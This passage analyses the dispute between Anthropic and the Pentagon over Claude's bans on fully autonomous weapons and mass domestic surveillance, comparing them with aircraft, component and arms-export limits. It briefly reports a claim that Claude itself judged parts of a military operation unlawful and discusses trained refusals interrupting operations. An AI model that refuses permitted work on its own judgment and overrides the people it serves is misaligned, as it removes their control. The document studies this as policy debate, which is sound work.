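The tank in the story differs from Claude in two important ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not shut off a model that the Pentagon had deployed. The customer also knew about the company's two bans before delivery. Ball points out that the Biden administration agreed to them and the Trump administration accepted them again when it expanded the deal. Under the tank argument, a manufacturer may refuse part of a sale, and it does so when it sells tanks on the written condition that nobody sends them to a certain region.

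Amuse on X also claims that Claude itself judged parts of the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro to be unlawful. The court's account mentions only questions from an Anthropic executive.

Trained refusals are the closest AI equivalent of a tank that will not start. *Secretary of War tweets that Anthropic is now a supply chain*, an online discussion, includes an unattributed account in which refusals built into a model are acceptable and usage policies are the problem. A commenter there finds this confusing, with good reason, because a refusal interrupts an operation more directly than a contract clause does. The D.C. Circuit later treated the trained restrictions as a large part of the risk.

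Restrictions on use are also common in defence contracts. Ball lists limits on the countries where a force may use a communications system such as Starlink, on the conditions for which a maker has certified a jet, and on who owns the know-how. Most of these examples concern engineering, geography or property. A ban on a whole category of lawful military activity is rarer, so thezvi goes a little too far in *A Tale of Three Contracts* in calling restrictions like Anthropic's entirely ordinary. Ball thinks it was probably unwise to agree to such a ban.

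Procurement law gives suppliers some support. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other trade associations, explains that since 1994 Congress has told agencies to buy commercially available products as far as practicable. Agencies normally buy them on commercial terms and add clauses that the law requires or that fit standard practice. Congress wanted to avoid the cost and delay of custom development. A government that buys what other customers buy should expect the same terms, although the policy doesn't stop it from rejecting a term and declining to buy.

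Fortune (2026) notes that officials would ordinarily insist that contractors build in safeguards, just as they require seat belts and airbags in cars. The comparison works for safeguards against error, but it does not help much with bans on using a model for a particular purpose, since a seat belt does not restrict where the driver may go.

The customer can also buy elsewhere. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeal judges that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon switch from Claude. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that freedom of contract and of conscience are part of the law that binds both companies and the government, and that a company therefore owes the military nothing beyond what the law requires.

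In practice, switching takes time. Ball writes that Claude was the only leading language model available for classified work until shortly before the break. According to TechNet's brief, contractors use Claude to write code for their products and to test those products, and often cannot tell which lines it wrote. The associations wrote the brief in support of Anthropic, but it is some of the best evidence for the Pentagon's fear of dependence.

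However, dependence on code written by Claude gives Anthropic little power over the customer, because the finished code runs without Claude and a refusal cannot stop it. The danger Thayer describes arises when a headquarters needs the model's answers during an operation and has no tested replacement.

Ball proposes remedies that would have dealt with both the bans and the subcontractors. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and explained publicly that it would not accept policy limits. It could have advised its contractors to avoid such terms, or written a procurement rule for classified AI that gave subcontractors a deadline to waive them. Any of these would have fully addressed the tank argument, which supports a right to refuse Anthropic's terms. The supply chain designation needs a separate justification.

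### Why the two bans come out differently

Ball's distinction between technical and policy limits depends on both the reason for a limit and its form, and a limit can have a technical reason but the form of a policy limit. Anthropic bans the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons largely because it considers them too unreliable. Ball likens this technical reason to a manufacturer's statement of the conditions for which it has certified a jet. But the ban has the form of a policy limit because it forbids the use outright, gives no figure and names nobody who could lift it.

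The parties could rewrite the ban to match the reason for it. The contract would state that nobody had validated the model for attacks without a human decision, and would set a reliability threshold for lifting the ban. A testing office outside the command that wanted the weapon would judge the test results. Anthropic would supply what it knew about the model's failures, as a manufacturer does for the Navy, but would have no vote.

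A supplier has one good reason to want more than a disclaimer, which is that an autonomous weapon can kill people who never signed the contract. An air force that flies a jet too high mainly risks its own pilot and aircraft. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a tractor for a gun, it can kill a farmer, and voiding the customer's warranty does nothing for him. Civil aviation protects third parties with a law that binds the pilot. No comparable law covers fully autonomous weapons, so a supplier that relied on a disclaimer would leave the farmer's safety entirely to the customer. This justifies a ban only until the model has passed the tests.

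Mass domestic surveillance is different because the objection to it grows stronger as models improve. Testers could measure the risk that Claude collects too much by mistake, but the rest of the objection is about how much a government should know about its citizens.

Among the older practices, an end-use condition on exported arms is closest to Anthropic's surveillance ban, because both restrict what a working product may be used for. But a government sets the arms condition for another government and answers to voters for its choice, while Anthropic set the surveillance ban for its own government. Anthropic knows more than Congress about how Claude fails, but it has no comparable advantage in judging how much privacy citizens should give up. The argument that elected officials should decide is therefore much stronger against the surveillance ban than against the weapons ban.

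An outside limit is also more necessary for surveillance. An end-use condition has some force because one state sets it and another uses the weapons. With domestic surveillance, the agency that wants the records also gives the first opinion on whether it may lawfully have them. Thompson, who firmly opposes letting Amodei decide, admits to "tremendous discomfort" on this point, because many apparent protections came only from the effort that surveillance used to take. He proposes new law and stronger oversight. Ball agrees that a law is the proper route but doubts that Congress will pass one soon.

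### Where AI limits fall short of equipment limits

A limit on an aircraft works well because many institutions support it. One party measures the boundary, another checks the measurement, and crews know who may permit an exception. The documentation also changes when the product does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2011), from the rules for small aircraft, requires each flight manual to contain a means of recording its revisions.

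An AI model and the policy governing it can change at different times. A new model may be released under a policy that nobody has reconsidered, or the policy may change while the model stays the same. The table compares the two bans in Anthropic's military terms with the older limits.

| Feature | Aircraft | Electronic component | Exported arms | Claude's two military bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
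| Measured boundary | Speed, altitude, weight and temperature | Voltage and temperature | Seldom, as most conditions concern purpose | None |
| Independent certifier | The FAA, or the armed service for its own aircraft | None for ordinary parts | None, as the selling government decides | None, though the Pentagon tests each new model's performance |
| Override authority | The pilot in an emergency, or the airworthiness authority | The buyer, at its own risk | The selling government | In dispute between supplier and customer |
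| Visibility of breaches | Good, from flight recorders and inspections | Poor, often until the part fails | Fair for who holds the weapons, poor for how they use them | Poor, as only the customer can see the prompts |
| Revision when the product changes | The maker revises the manual and the regulator approves it | The maker issues a new data sheet | Conditions usually stay the same | No automatic review when a new model arrives |
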